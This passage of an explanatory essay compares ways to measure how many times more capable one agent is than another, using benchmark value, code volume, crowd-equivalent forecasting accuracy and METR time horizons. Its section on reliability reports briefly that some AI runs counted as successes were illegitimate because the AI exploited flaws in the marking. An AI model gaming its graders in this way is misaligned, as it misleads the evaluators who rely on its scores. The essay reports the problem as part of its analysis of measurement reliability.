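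The 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total. If the projects Fable 5 succeeded on were of average value, people had earned about $23,000 for them, or 0.16 times what all the professionals earned. But those professionals each worked in their own field. If the projects were spread evenly over the 23 fields, a freelancer who could do every project in one field and none in the others would score 4.3%. Fable 5 did 3.7 times as much as that freelancer would. Like the ARC-AGI-3 score, this score is capped at 100%, so no AI can get a multiplier above 1 against all the professionals together.

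AI scores much higher on OpenAI's GDPval, which looks similar. Experts from 44 occupations compare an AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 did at least as well as the professional about 71% of the time. No AI had then reached 5% on the Remote Labor Index. GDPval's tasks are shorter, and many of them ask for a document, a spreadsheet or slides, which suit language models better than an animated video does. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us*, expect progress on both tests to go along with real usefulness. They also point out that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even a very high score would not show that AI could do a whole job.

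### Counting lines of code

Counting output is simpler than pricing it, and it can give very large multiples. In an October 2026 securities filing, Anthropic reported that its engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Its model Claude wrote over 90% of the code in September, so the figure measures the output of engineers together with the AI they direct.

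Few people would conclude that these engineers are 45 times as productive. By the square-root rule that Kwa applied to Anthropic's earlier eightfold increase, 45 times the code would mean about 6.7 times the research output. METR's estimate of the company's pace of improvement in October is lower still, at about twice the earlier pace.

The 1968 experiment shows why the amount of code is a poor measure of value. All the algebra programs had to pass the same tests, yet the longest had six times as many instructions as the shortest. By that count, its author produced six times as much, although a user would have noticed no difference except perhaps a slower program. Sackman and colleagues found that more experienced programmers tended somewhat to write shorter, faster programs, so counting instructions would tend to rank them lower. It would also assign negative output to an engineer who simplified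 a program by deleting 2,000 lines.

Measuring output by its price is meant to solve this problem, since buyers don't pay six times as much for a program just because it is six times as long. But the price of work also depends on how many others can do it.

### When a mind can be copied

Suppose a human translator, B, earns $40 an hour, and an AI, A, translates just as well and as fast. While there is only one copy of A, its owner can also charge $40, and the earnings multiplier is 1. Then the owner runs a million copies, which cost 40 cents an hour each. Other companies offer equally good models, and competition pushes the price down to about 40 cents. Each copy of A now earns a hundredth of what the first copy did, although it translates just as well.

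If B kept translating at the new price, B's pay would fall too and the multiplier would go back to 1. But B can find another job. If that job pays $30 an hour, A earns 1/75 as much as B. The multiplier has gone from 1 to 1/75, though neither person's abilities have changed.

The combined earnings of all the copies don't measure how well A translates either, because they depend on how much more translation people want when it gets cheaper. If the price falls to a hundredth of what it was and people order 50 times as much, the copies together earn half of what translators used to earn. If people order 200 times as much, the copies earn twice what translators did.

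The same thing happens, less dramatically, when the supply of able people grows. In the symposium's model of executive pay, doubling the number of managers at every level of talent cuts the pay of the 250th best manager by almost 40%. The new 250th best is slightly more talented than the old one, because there are more people near the top, but earns much less. If the formula still held for a thousandfold increase, the 250th best manager's pay would fall by 99%.

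One remedy is to value A's work at the prices people charged before the copying began. The Remote Labor Index in effect does this, since its $144,000 is what clients paid human professionals. This works for 240 projects, but not if a million copies each finish a $600 project every day. Their work would then be valued at $600 million a day, even though clients would never have ordered that much at the old price.

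### Taste, luck and capital

Even among people, who can't be copied, earnings depend on many things besides intelligence. A star footballer can earn a hundred times as much as a leading mathematician because far more people want to watch football than read proofs. The mathematician may publish a theorem that engineers use for centuries and earn nothing from it. In *Beyond Smart*, Graham (2021) distinguishes intelligence from achievement even within intellectual work. Universities contain many very smart people who achieve little, and Graham would rather be less smart and discover a lot than be smarter and discover nothing. On that view, even a perfect measure of achievement would not measure intelligence, though it might measure something more important.

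Luck matters most where the differences in ability are smallest. Outlook Business' *Scaling peaks* makes this point about the music industry, where barely perceptible differences in quality separate the best from the rest. Suppose the listeners in the two-pianist example can't tell who is better and all follow one critic, whose judgement of each pianist has a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. Although A is still 1% better, B will win the hundredfold prize 44% of the time.

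Capital can produce even larger ratios. If two investors both make 5% a year, the one who starts with $1 million earns $50,000 and the one who starts with $1,000 earns $50. The richer investor earns a thousand times as much with the same skill. Comparing percentage returns would correct for capital here, but most people don't report what share of their income they owe to a rich family or a good school.

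A defender of earnings can reply that averaging over many people removes much of this. If luck is independent of ability, its effect on the average of 10,000 people is a hundredth of its effect on one person. The Finnish data have more than 3,000 men in each percentile of earnings, so luck can hardly account for the shape of that curve. But an average gives a multiplier for groups, not for a particular A and B. Averaging also doesn't remove the effects of factors that are correlated with ability, such as wealthy parents who pay for better schools, or that affect a whole occupation, such as the rise in Swedish bankers' pay.

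A tester can run the same AI model repeatedly from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a human career. Every run of Vending-Bench 2 starts with the same amount of money, so differences in capital don't affect the results. Using a thousand runs instead of five would also remove nearly all the effect of luck, but earnings would still depend on what the simulated customers like to buy.

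## Forecasting as accurately as a vote of n people

Suppose A predicts elections as accurately as a group of 50 people like B who average their predictions. A's equivalent group size is then 50, so by this measure A is 50 times smarter than B.

Like other equivalent numbers, this one doesn't require a ratio scale for accuracy. Forecasts are scored against what happens, so the score doesn't depend on what customers like or how many others could have made the same forecast. The examiner doesn't have to know the answers, so the method can measure agents who are smarter than their examiners. An AI also can't have memorised the answers to questions about future events, such as next month's election.

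### Majority votes

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet worked out how accurate a majority vote is on a yes-or-no question. As *How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers* (2012) explains, his jury theorem assumes that one of the two answers is correct and that each voter independently picks it with probability p. If p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right, and a very large one is almost certain to be.

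Take voters who are each right 60% of the time. A majority of three is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%.

For any odd number of voters n, we add up the chances of every possible winning majority, from k = (n + 1)/2 correct votes to k = n:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n.

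| Voters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 51% | Each right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 51.5% | 35.2% |
| 11 | 75% | 53% | 25% |
| 41 | 90% | 55% | 10% |
| 101 | 98% | 58% | 2% |

If A is right 90% of the time and B 60%, it takes a vote of 41 Bs to match A. If B is right 51% of the time, it takes about 4,100. If B is right 80% of the time, three Bs come close, at 89.6%. So n depends heavily on B's accuracy, and becomes very large when B is only slightly better than chance. If B is right 40% of the time, adding more Bs makes the vote less accurate, so no number of them could match A.

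### Averaging estimates

When the answer is a number, such as next year's inflation rate, the group can average its members' estimates. Suppose each forecaster's error is zero on average and has variance V, so V is also a single forecaster's expected squared error. Let r be the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

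The group's error is the sum of the n individual errors divided by n. Squaring it gives n² products, divided by n². In n of these products, a person's error is multiplied by itself, which gives V on average. The other n(n − 1) products multiply the errors of two different people, which gives rV on average. The group's expected squared error is therefore

(nV + n(n − 1)rV) / n² = V(r + (1 − r)/n).

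If A's expected squared error is e, we set e equal to the group's error and solve for n:

n = (1 − r) / (e/V − r).

With independent errors, r is zero and n is simply V/e. An agent with a quarter of B's squared error then matches four Bs, so the equivalent number and the direct ratio agree. With correlated errors, they don't:

| A's squared error as a share of B's | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.4 |
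|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 6 | 16 | none |
| 0.21 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 80 | none |
| 0.2 | 5 | 9 | none | none |

"None" means that no number of Bs could match A. As the group grows, (1 − r)/n shrinks towards zero, but r stays the same, so the group's squared error can't fall below rV. Averaging cancels the errors that people make separately, because some guess too high and others too low, but it doesn't reduce the errors they share. If a poll overstates a candidate's support by three points and everybody relies on that poll, the average forecast will be three points too high, however many forecasters there are.

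An A who notices the flaw in the poll would beat a crowd of any size, but that hardly makes A infinitely smart. With r = 0.2, an agent reaches the ceiling when its squared error is a fifth of B's, so its typical error is about 2.2 times smaller. The multiplier also grows very fast just below the ceiling. An agent that matches 100 Bs has 20.8% of B's squared error, and one that matches 1,000 Bs has 20.08%. Alexandr Wang's "1000x" would therefore have only about 3% less squared error than "100x".

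### Forecasting with probabilities

Forecasters usually give probabilities rather than a yes or no, and researchers often grade them with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who gives an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

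The formula for averaging also works for Brier scores, but the errors are highly correlated because chance affects everybody's score. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%, and each forecaster is equally likely to say 60% or 80%. A forecaster who knew the true chance would score 0.21 on average, since nobody can know whether it will rain. Each of these forecasters scores 0.22 on average, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is 0.95. The average of n independent forecasts scores 0.21 + 0.01/n, which is 0.211 for a group of ten and 0.21001 for a group of 1,000. A very large multiplier may therefore correspond to a tiny gain in accuracy.

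Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have argued that people, especially in teams, are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict about events such as elections. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes their prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitics, and calls it a great test case for whether AI will pull far ahead of people in messy skills. Equivalent group size would be a poor way to test their prediction, because even if Kapoor and Narayanan are right, an AI could match 1,000 forecasters by being very slightly closer to the limit than ten forecasters are.

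### Crowds in an IQ test and a casino

In *Crowd IQ*, Bachrach, Graepel and colleagues (2012) combined people's answers to a standard IQ questionnaire, by majority vote or with a statistical model, and scored the result as if one person had given it. The crowd's IQ rose quickly as they added people and then levelled off. Small, homogeneous crowds scored significantly higher than their most intelligent member.

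Crowd IQ avoids the problem that IQ scores have no true zero. If ten people with an IQ of 100 together score 115, then a person with an IQ of 115 is equivalent to ten of them, without dividing 115 by 100. But the crowd's score stops improving at some level, and no group, however large, is equivalent to a person who scores above it.

Adding voters may not make a vote more accurate. Suppose a question has eight options and 30% of people pick the right one. If the rest spread evenly over the seven wrong options, each of those gets 10% of the votes, and a large crowd is almost certain to choose the right answer even though most of its members got it wrong. But if 40% pick the same tempting wrong option, a large crowd is almost certain to choose that one, and adding people makes this error more likely.

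The errors in the casino data were close to independent. Van Dolder and van den Assem studied a yearly contest at a Dutch casino in which several hundred thousand people guessed the number of objects in a glass container. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Crowds Are Wise (And One's A Crowd)*, averaging two people's guesses roughly halved the error, and averaging ten removed about 90% of it. In very large crowds the error approached zero. This matches the formula for squared errors when r is zero. By that standard, someone whose squared error was a tenth of the average visitor's would be as accurate as the average of ten visitors' guesses.

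Some people played more than once, so van Dolder and van den Assem could also average guesses by the same person. This helped much less than averaging guesses by different people. Even infinitely many guesses by one person would leave about half of the error, as the formula predicts for r = 0.5. Their average would be about as accurate as the average of one guess each from two people. Waiting longer between guesses made them less correlated and their average more accurate.

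Astral Codex Ten ran a similar test on nearly 7,000 readers, who estimated the distance from Paris to Moscow. A single reader was typically off by 918 kilometres and a pair by 714, a reduction of 22%. Halving the squared error would have reduced the error in kilometres by about 29%, so a second reader helped somewhat less than a second casino visitor. A second guess by the same reader cut the error by 13 kilometres at most. The crowd of all respondents did worse than the average crowd of 100. That may have been bad luck, since there was only one crowd of that size, but it means we can't use the survey to distinguish an agent as accurate as 100 readers from one as accurate as 7,000.

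### Superforecasters

Counting objects in a jar takes little intelligence, so forecasting tournaments are a better test. From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, had five teams compete to answer hundreds of questions, mostly about geopolitics. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers online and won. Each year the project named the most accurate 2% of its volunteers superforecasters and let them work together in teams the next year.

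Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, collects the project's results. Teams of ordinary forecasters beat the crowd by about 10%, prediction markets beat those teams by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. Kokotajlo takes these percentages to mean reductions in Brier score. Multiplying them gives the following scores:

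| Forecast | Brier score relative to the crowd's |
|---|---|
| Crowd | 1 |
| Teams of ordinary forecasters | 0.90 |
| Prediction markets | 0.72 |
| Teams of superforecasters | 0.50 to 0.61 |

Averaging the forecasts of hundreds of people already removes nearly all the error that averaging can remove. Adding thousands more people of the same kind could not reduce the crowd's score by 40% or 50%. So probably no number of ordinary forecasters, combined by simple averaging, would match a team of superforecasters.

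The same tournament gives another multiplier, measured in days instead of people. Superforecasters predicting events 300 days ahead were more accurate than ordinary forecasters predicting events 100 days ahead, so they could forecast more than three times as far ahead with the same accuracy. This multiplier is finite, unlike the equivalent group size.

The best individual in the second year, Doug Lorch, had a Brier score of 0.14. The project used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2 (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023, *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*), so this is 0.07 on the scale used here. Lorch was about as accurate as the project's official forecast, which combined its volunteers' predictions. That would make Lorch equal to a very large group, but the best of thousands of forecasters was probably lucky as well as skilled. Luck can't explain everything, since about 70% of superforecasters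 kept their status from one year to the next.

### A contest with 508 people

In January 2022, the blogger Scott Alexander and two statisticians asked 508 people for probabilities on 71 yes-or-no questions about the coming year, such as whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Participants could research each question for up to five minutes. Isegoria, a blog that reprints part of Alexander's report, gives the results:

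| Forecast | Percentile among the 508 |
|---|---|
| Saying 50% every time | 11th |
| Median superforecaster | 84th |
| Average of all 508 | 84th |
| Average of 12 superforecasters | 97th |
| Prediction markets | 99.5th |

The median superforecaster and the average of all 508 participants did equally well, but the contest was too short to tell whether a superforecaster is as accurate as a crowd of 50, 508 or 5,000. If r were 0.2, a crowd of 50 would have a squared error only 7% higher than a crowd of 508, and 71 questions are too few to measure such a small difference.

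About 80 participants beat the average of everyone. Taken at face value, this result means that no crowd of ordinary participants would match them, although some were surely just lucky. The markets' result is also hard to interpret, because traders could spend as long as they liked on each question. Anyone reporting an equivalent group size should therefore state how much time A and the Bs had.

### Choosing the crowd

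The contest also shows how much n depends on the reference agent. An agent at the 90th percentile did better than the average of all 508 participants, so it may have no finite equivalent group size among them. But it did worse than the average of 12 superforecasters, so its equivalent group size in superforecasters is less than 12.

The formula also assumes that all the Bs are equally good, but in practice a larger group often includes worse forecasters. If two people's errors are independent, with variances V₁ and V₂, their average has a variance of (V₁ + V₂)/4. This is more than V₁ if V₂ is more than three times V₁, in which case the better forecaster would be more accurate alone.

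This has also happened with AI on the forecasting site Metaculus, which runs tournaments where AI systems (bots) answer the same questions as ten professional forecasters chosen for their records on the site. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* compares teams of the best two bots, the best three and so on, ranking the bots on a separate set of questions. The best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals, where zero would be a tie. Teams of two to ten scored around −2, and larger teams did worse. For the summer tournament, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for a team of the ten best bots and −12.08 for all 274 together.

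An agent that scored −6 in the summer would have done worse than the combined forecast of ten bots but better than that of 274. It would make no sense to count how many bots it takes to match this agent, because adding bots beyond ten makes the combined forecast worse. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite research finding that the skill of a crowd's members may matter more than the method of combining their forecasts. To give a meaningful n, a tester should draw the Bs at random from one population and state which population it is.

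### Combining the forecasts

Averaging is the simplest way to combine forecasts, but it can waste information. Suppose five people each give an event a 50% chance, and then each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%. But each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by 7/3, so all five together give odds of (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, which is a probability of 98.6%. If A has seen all the evidence and says 98.6%, five such people can match A by multiplying their odds, but no number of them can by averaging.

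In practice, forecasters share much of their evidence, so multiplying all their odds would make the group far too confident. The Good Judgment Project used a compromise called extremizing, which means averaging the forecasts and then moving the result further from 50%. The gain over a simple average can be small. In the 508-person contest, one of the more elaborate methods reached the 85th percentile, while a simple average reached the 84th.

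Discussion can make a larger difference. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) describes an experiment in which a live audience of 5,180 people answered general-knowledge questions, first alone and then in groups of five that had to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the individual answers. So an agent as accurate as that four-group average would be equivalent to 20 people who discuss the questions in groups of five, or to more than 5,000 people who answer alone.

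This is surprising because discussion makes people's opinions less independent, which should raise r. But discussion lets people explain why an answer is wrong, which can correct an error that averaging would have kept. The groups also worked separately, so a mistake in one could not spread to the others.

A group can also give more weight to its better members. *How To Grade a Test Without Knowing the Answers* presents a model for estimating the right answers, people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions together from the pattern of responses. A crowd weighted this way should need fewer members to match A than one that counts every vote equally, so "A is worth 50 Bs" is incomplete without a description of how the Bs combine their forecasts.

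### AI against human crowds

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024) compared the forecasts of 12 language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, with those of people on 31 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. The median of the models' probabilities did not differ significantly in accuracy from the median forecast of the 925 people who answered at least one question.

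A much smaller human crowd might have done just as well, because the crowd had probably stopped improving long before it reached 925 members. Dividing 925 by 12 therefore doesn't show that each model was worth 77 people. With only 31 questions, the experiment could also have missed a considerable difference. An earlier study found that GPT-4 alone did not do significantly better than answering 50% every time.

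*Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports a much worse result for AI. The average forecast of a group of language models had about twice the Brier score of a prediction market. The paper attributes the contrast to differences between the human crowds. Schoenegger and colleagues compared the models with volunteers who each made a forecast at a single point in time. In a market, people respond to each other's trades, and someone who knows something the others don't can move the price. So AI could match one human crowd and be far behind another, even though both had hundreds of people.

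Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters*, tested single models on 464 Metaculus questions. The best ones were more accurate than the human crowd, as measured by Brier score, but significantly less accurate than a group of superforecasters.

### AI against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI with superforecasters in ForecastBench, a continuously updated test. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and others are generated automatically from data such as share prices. Lower scores are better. *Foresight Arena* (2026) reports that in an early round superforecasters scored 0.096, the general public about 0.121 and the best models 0.136, or 0.122 if they were shown the crowd's forecast on market questions. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports that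 the superforecasters' lead had shrunk to 0.017 points, and projects that AI would match them in November 2026 if the trend continued.

Parity came sooner. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The company Cassi AI built the best system, which breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, which often concern one-off events.

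The superforecasters' score is for a panel's median forecast, not one person's. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* called it unfair to compare one model with such a median, but this is the right comparison for finding an equivalent group size. If Cassi's system is as accurate as the panel, it is equivalent to at least several superforecasters. The test can't give a more exact number, because a small panel might have been nearly as accurate as the full one.

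Warren Hatch of Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes that anyone has shown parity. His main objection, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, is that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, on entirely different questions from those the newer AI systems answered. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Hatch has a commercial interest in the answer, but his objection is sound, and a new contest on shared questions would resolve it. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

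In Metaculus' tournaments, bots and Pros do answer the same questions. The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pro team's. The last column of the table converts the average score back into a ratio.

| Tournament | Bot team's score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome, compared with the Pros' |
|---|---|---|
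| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 11% lower |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% lower |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 16% lower |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 18% lower |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.2% lower |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% lower |

The last two differences are far from statistically significant, so ten good bots are now roughly as accurate as ten Pros. But one bot is not clearly as accurate as one Pro. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. Wilson reports that in summer four Pros did, and that Pros took six of the top ten places.

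The ranking of individuals may overstate the Pros' lead, because they could see each other's forecasts and discuss the questions, while the bots worked separately. A single Pro's forecast may therefore reflect some of the other nine's judgment. To measure an equivalent group size, the tester would have to keep the Pros apart until everyone had answered.

Other contests suggest that AI and human forecasters are close. An AI from the company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by 20 August a bot led the summer Cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, describes these contests as exhibitions rather than strict head-to-head tests. In November, Scott Alexander concluded in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI equals or beats top humans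 on traditional forecasting questions.

Experts Alexander consulted thought that AI was still worse than the best superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a change in policing would affect crime. The same AI may therefore be as accurate as a vote of several superforecasters on one type of question and less accurate than a single superforecaster on another.

### Many copies of the same mistake

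The ceiling on group size matters especially when the Bs are AI systems. Running one model a thousand times costs little, but the copies share their training and therefore many of their errors. They are probably more like one casino visitor guessing repeatedly than like a thousand visitors.

Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) cites evidence that leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, so choosing the most accurate individual models doesn't necessarily produce the best group. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise says that weaker forecasters can add more to a group than stronger but redundant ones.

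Suppose a model's forecasts have an error variance of 1. If we average them with the forecasts of an equally accurate model, and the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the variance falls only to 0.95. If we instead use a model that has twice the variance but independent errors, it falls to 0.75. The less accurate model reduces the variance more, so an agent's accuracy alone does not determine how much it adds to a group.

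People may also become more alike as they use AI. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a new form of social influence, a single authoritative source that many people consult in private. In one experiment cited in *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), people with an AI assistant made forecasts that were 24% to 28% more accurate. But if everyone asks the same assistant, they will share its errors, and a vote of a hundred people might be little more accurate than one person's forecast. If A avoided those errors, A could then be more accurate than a vote of any number of people, without having improved.

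### Copying the crowd

The easiest way to be as accurate as 1,000 people is to look up their average forecast and repeat it. An agent that did this would have an equivalent group size of 1,000 without knowing anything about the question.

This is a problem for AI results because published forecasts are common. On ForecastBench's market questions, entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked whether any forecaster did better than that price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse. None clearly did better once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested, though Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came close. So Cassi's system may have matched the superforecasters on these questions, but anyone could have matched the market by copying the price.

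In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.497 over 104 football matches and the bookmakers' odds scored 0.498, on a version of the Brier score for wins, draws and losses. The model could look up information before each match, and its probabilities were almost identical to the bookmakers'. It may have worked them out itself or found the odds online.

Beating the crowd is better evidence than matching it, because a forecaster can't beat the crowd by copying its estimates. In *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026), a journalist compared the startup Samaya's AI with analysts' estimates of companies' quarterly earnings, and the AI was more accurate 40 times out of 50. If both were equally accurate, the AI would do this well by chance about once in 100,000 tries.

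Even so, 40 wins out of 50 can't be converted into a number of analysts, because they show how often the AI was closer, not by how much. Analysts also share a bias, since most large American companies report higher earnings than analysts expected. An agent might therefore win most of the time by adding a few per cent to each estimate, which is a good idea but doesn't require the intelligence of a thousand analysts.

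### Forecasting skill and intelligence

People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to forecast better, but Kokotajlo notes that political knowledge, open-mindedness, training and frequent updating also predict accuracy. Tetlock claims that a commitment to updating one's beliefs and improving oneself predicts who will become a superforecaster about three times as strongly as intelligence does, though Kokotajlo could find no data behind that figure.

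Part of AI's success may also come from speed and patience. De Neufville estimates that an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. For one question, Preseen's AI read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters to learn the Pope's travel plans. If a person with a week to spare would have found the same documents and drawn the same conclusions, the AI is faster at forecasting but not better. Giving each B a week for every question would show whether the AI is better or only faster, but few forecasters would agree to spend a week on each of 100 questions.

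## Solving harder problems: task length, bits of difficulty and computing power

On one view, being smarter mainly means being able to solve problems that others can't solve at all. Working speed, earnings and vocabulary don't measure this ability, because they mostly compare two agents on things that both can do. For example, generations of mathematicians failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and reading faster or knowing more words would not have helped them much.

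Measuring how many times smarter A is than B by the problems they can solve requires a number for each problem's difficulty. If A can solve problems up to difficulty 60 and B up to difficulty 30, A is twice as smart, provided that difficulty has a true zero and a fixed unit. Exam boards usually measure difficulty by the share of candidates who fail, but this gives the same score to every question that everybody fails, even if one is much harder than another. Researchers have also measured difficulty by how long a skilled person takes, how long a blind search for the answer would take, and how much computing power is needed to train an AI that succeeds.

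### How METR calculates a time horizon

An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR has applied it to newer systems.

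METR starts with a set of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark. By 2026 there were 228. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the length of the task. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

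The AI then attempts each task about six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = a − b × log₂(t),

where t is the length of the task in minutes, a is higher for abler systems, and b says how much the log-odds fall each time the length doubles. At a success rate of 50% the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. With a = 3.6 and b = 0.6, that is 2⁶, or 64 minutes. A success rate of 80% means log-odds of 1.39, so the same AI's 80% horizon is 2^((3.6 − 1.39)/0.6), or about 13 minutes.

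The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works on them. When AI agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so an AI with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could each do one.

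### From four minutes to a working week

GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November 2026, METR published new measurements that include much longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

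| Model | Year | 50% horizon | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes | 1 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 34 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5 hours | 75 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | 12 hours | 180 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 40 hours | 600 times |

According to Faisal, horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months, so they grow tenfold each year. At that rate, an AI with 1,000 times GPT-6 Astra's horizon would arrive in three years. Its horizon would be 40,000 hours, or 20 years of full-time work, and nobody could time people on enough tasks of that length to check this.

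Alexandr Wang's "1000x" compared an AI with humans, though, and a human's time horizon is hard to determine. METR bases its task lengths on the people who succeeded, so they measure how long success takes, not how many people would eventually succeed. A good engineer with unlimited time might complete half of all one-year tasks, or half of all ten-year tasks. Time horizons are therefore much better for comparing AI systems with each other than for comparing AI with people.

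### How reliable the ratio is

The longest horizons are also the least certain. In May 2026, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The set then contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* cites a METR report from the same month that put the best public models at about 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 61. Even if GPT-4's horizon were exactly four minutes, the multiplier could be anywhere from 75 to 915. According to the same report, at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks of more than eight hours were illegitimate, for example because the AI had exploited a flaw in the marking.

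Some errors cancel when we divide one horizon by another. METR's testers are new to each project, so they probably take longer than somebody who knows it well. If they take twice as long on every task, every horizon is double what it should be, but the ratios between horizons are still right. Much of the uncertainty seems to be of this kind. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%.

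Errors that affect only the best models don't cancel out in a ratio between models. METR's estimates of task length are noisy, and METR (2026) calculates that correcting for this might lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. A tenfold lead over an older model would then shrink to sevenfold, or in the worst case fourfold.

The multiplier can also depend on the success rate. Suppose B is the AI with a horizon of 64 minutes at 50% and 13 minutes at 80%. A has a horizon of 256 minutes at 50%, but its success rate falls more gradually with length (b = 0.4), so its 80% horizon is 23 minutes. A's horizon is then four times as long as B's at 50% but 1.8 times as long at 80%. The fourfold ratio is more relevant to somebody who can check the work and try again; otherwise the 1.8 is.

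### Does twice the horizon mean twice the ability?

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an AI might have a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of a task. Its success rate would then halve each time the task got longer by one horizon, as a radioactive substance halves with every half-life. Doubling the horizon would mean making fatal mistakes half as often, so an AI with twice the horizon could fairly be called "twice as reliable".

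But METR's figures for the best public models in May were 12 hours for the 50% horizon and 1.5 hours for the 80% horizon, which is an eighth as long. If the chance of failure were constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in difficulty, so an AI fails at some short ones and succeeds at some very long ones.

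METR's own curve gives doubling a different meaning. Suppose B has a horizon of one hour, A has a horizon of two, and b is 0.6 for both:

| Length of task | B succeeds | A succeeds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 91% | 95% | 1.04 |
| 1 hour | 50% | 65% | 1.3 |
| 16 hours | 8% | 14% | 1.7 |

At every task length in the table, A completes fewer than twice as many tasks as B, and A's odds of success are 1.8 times B's.

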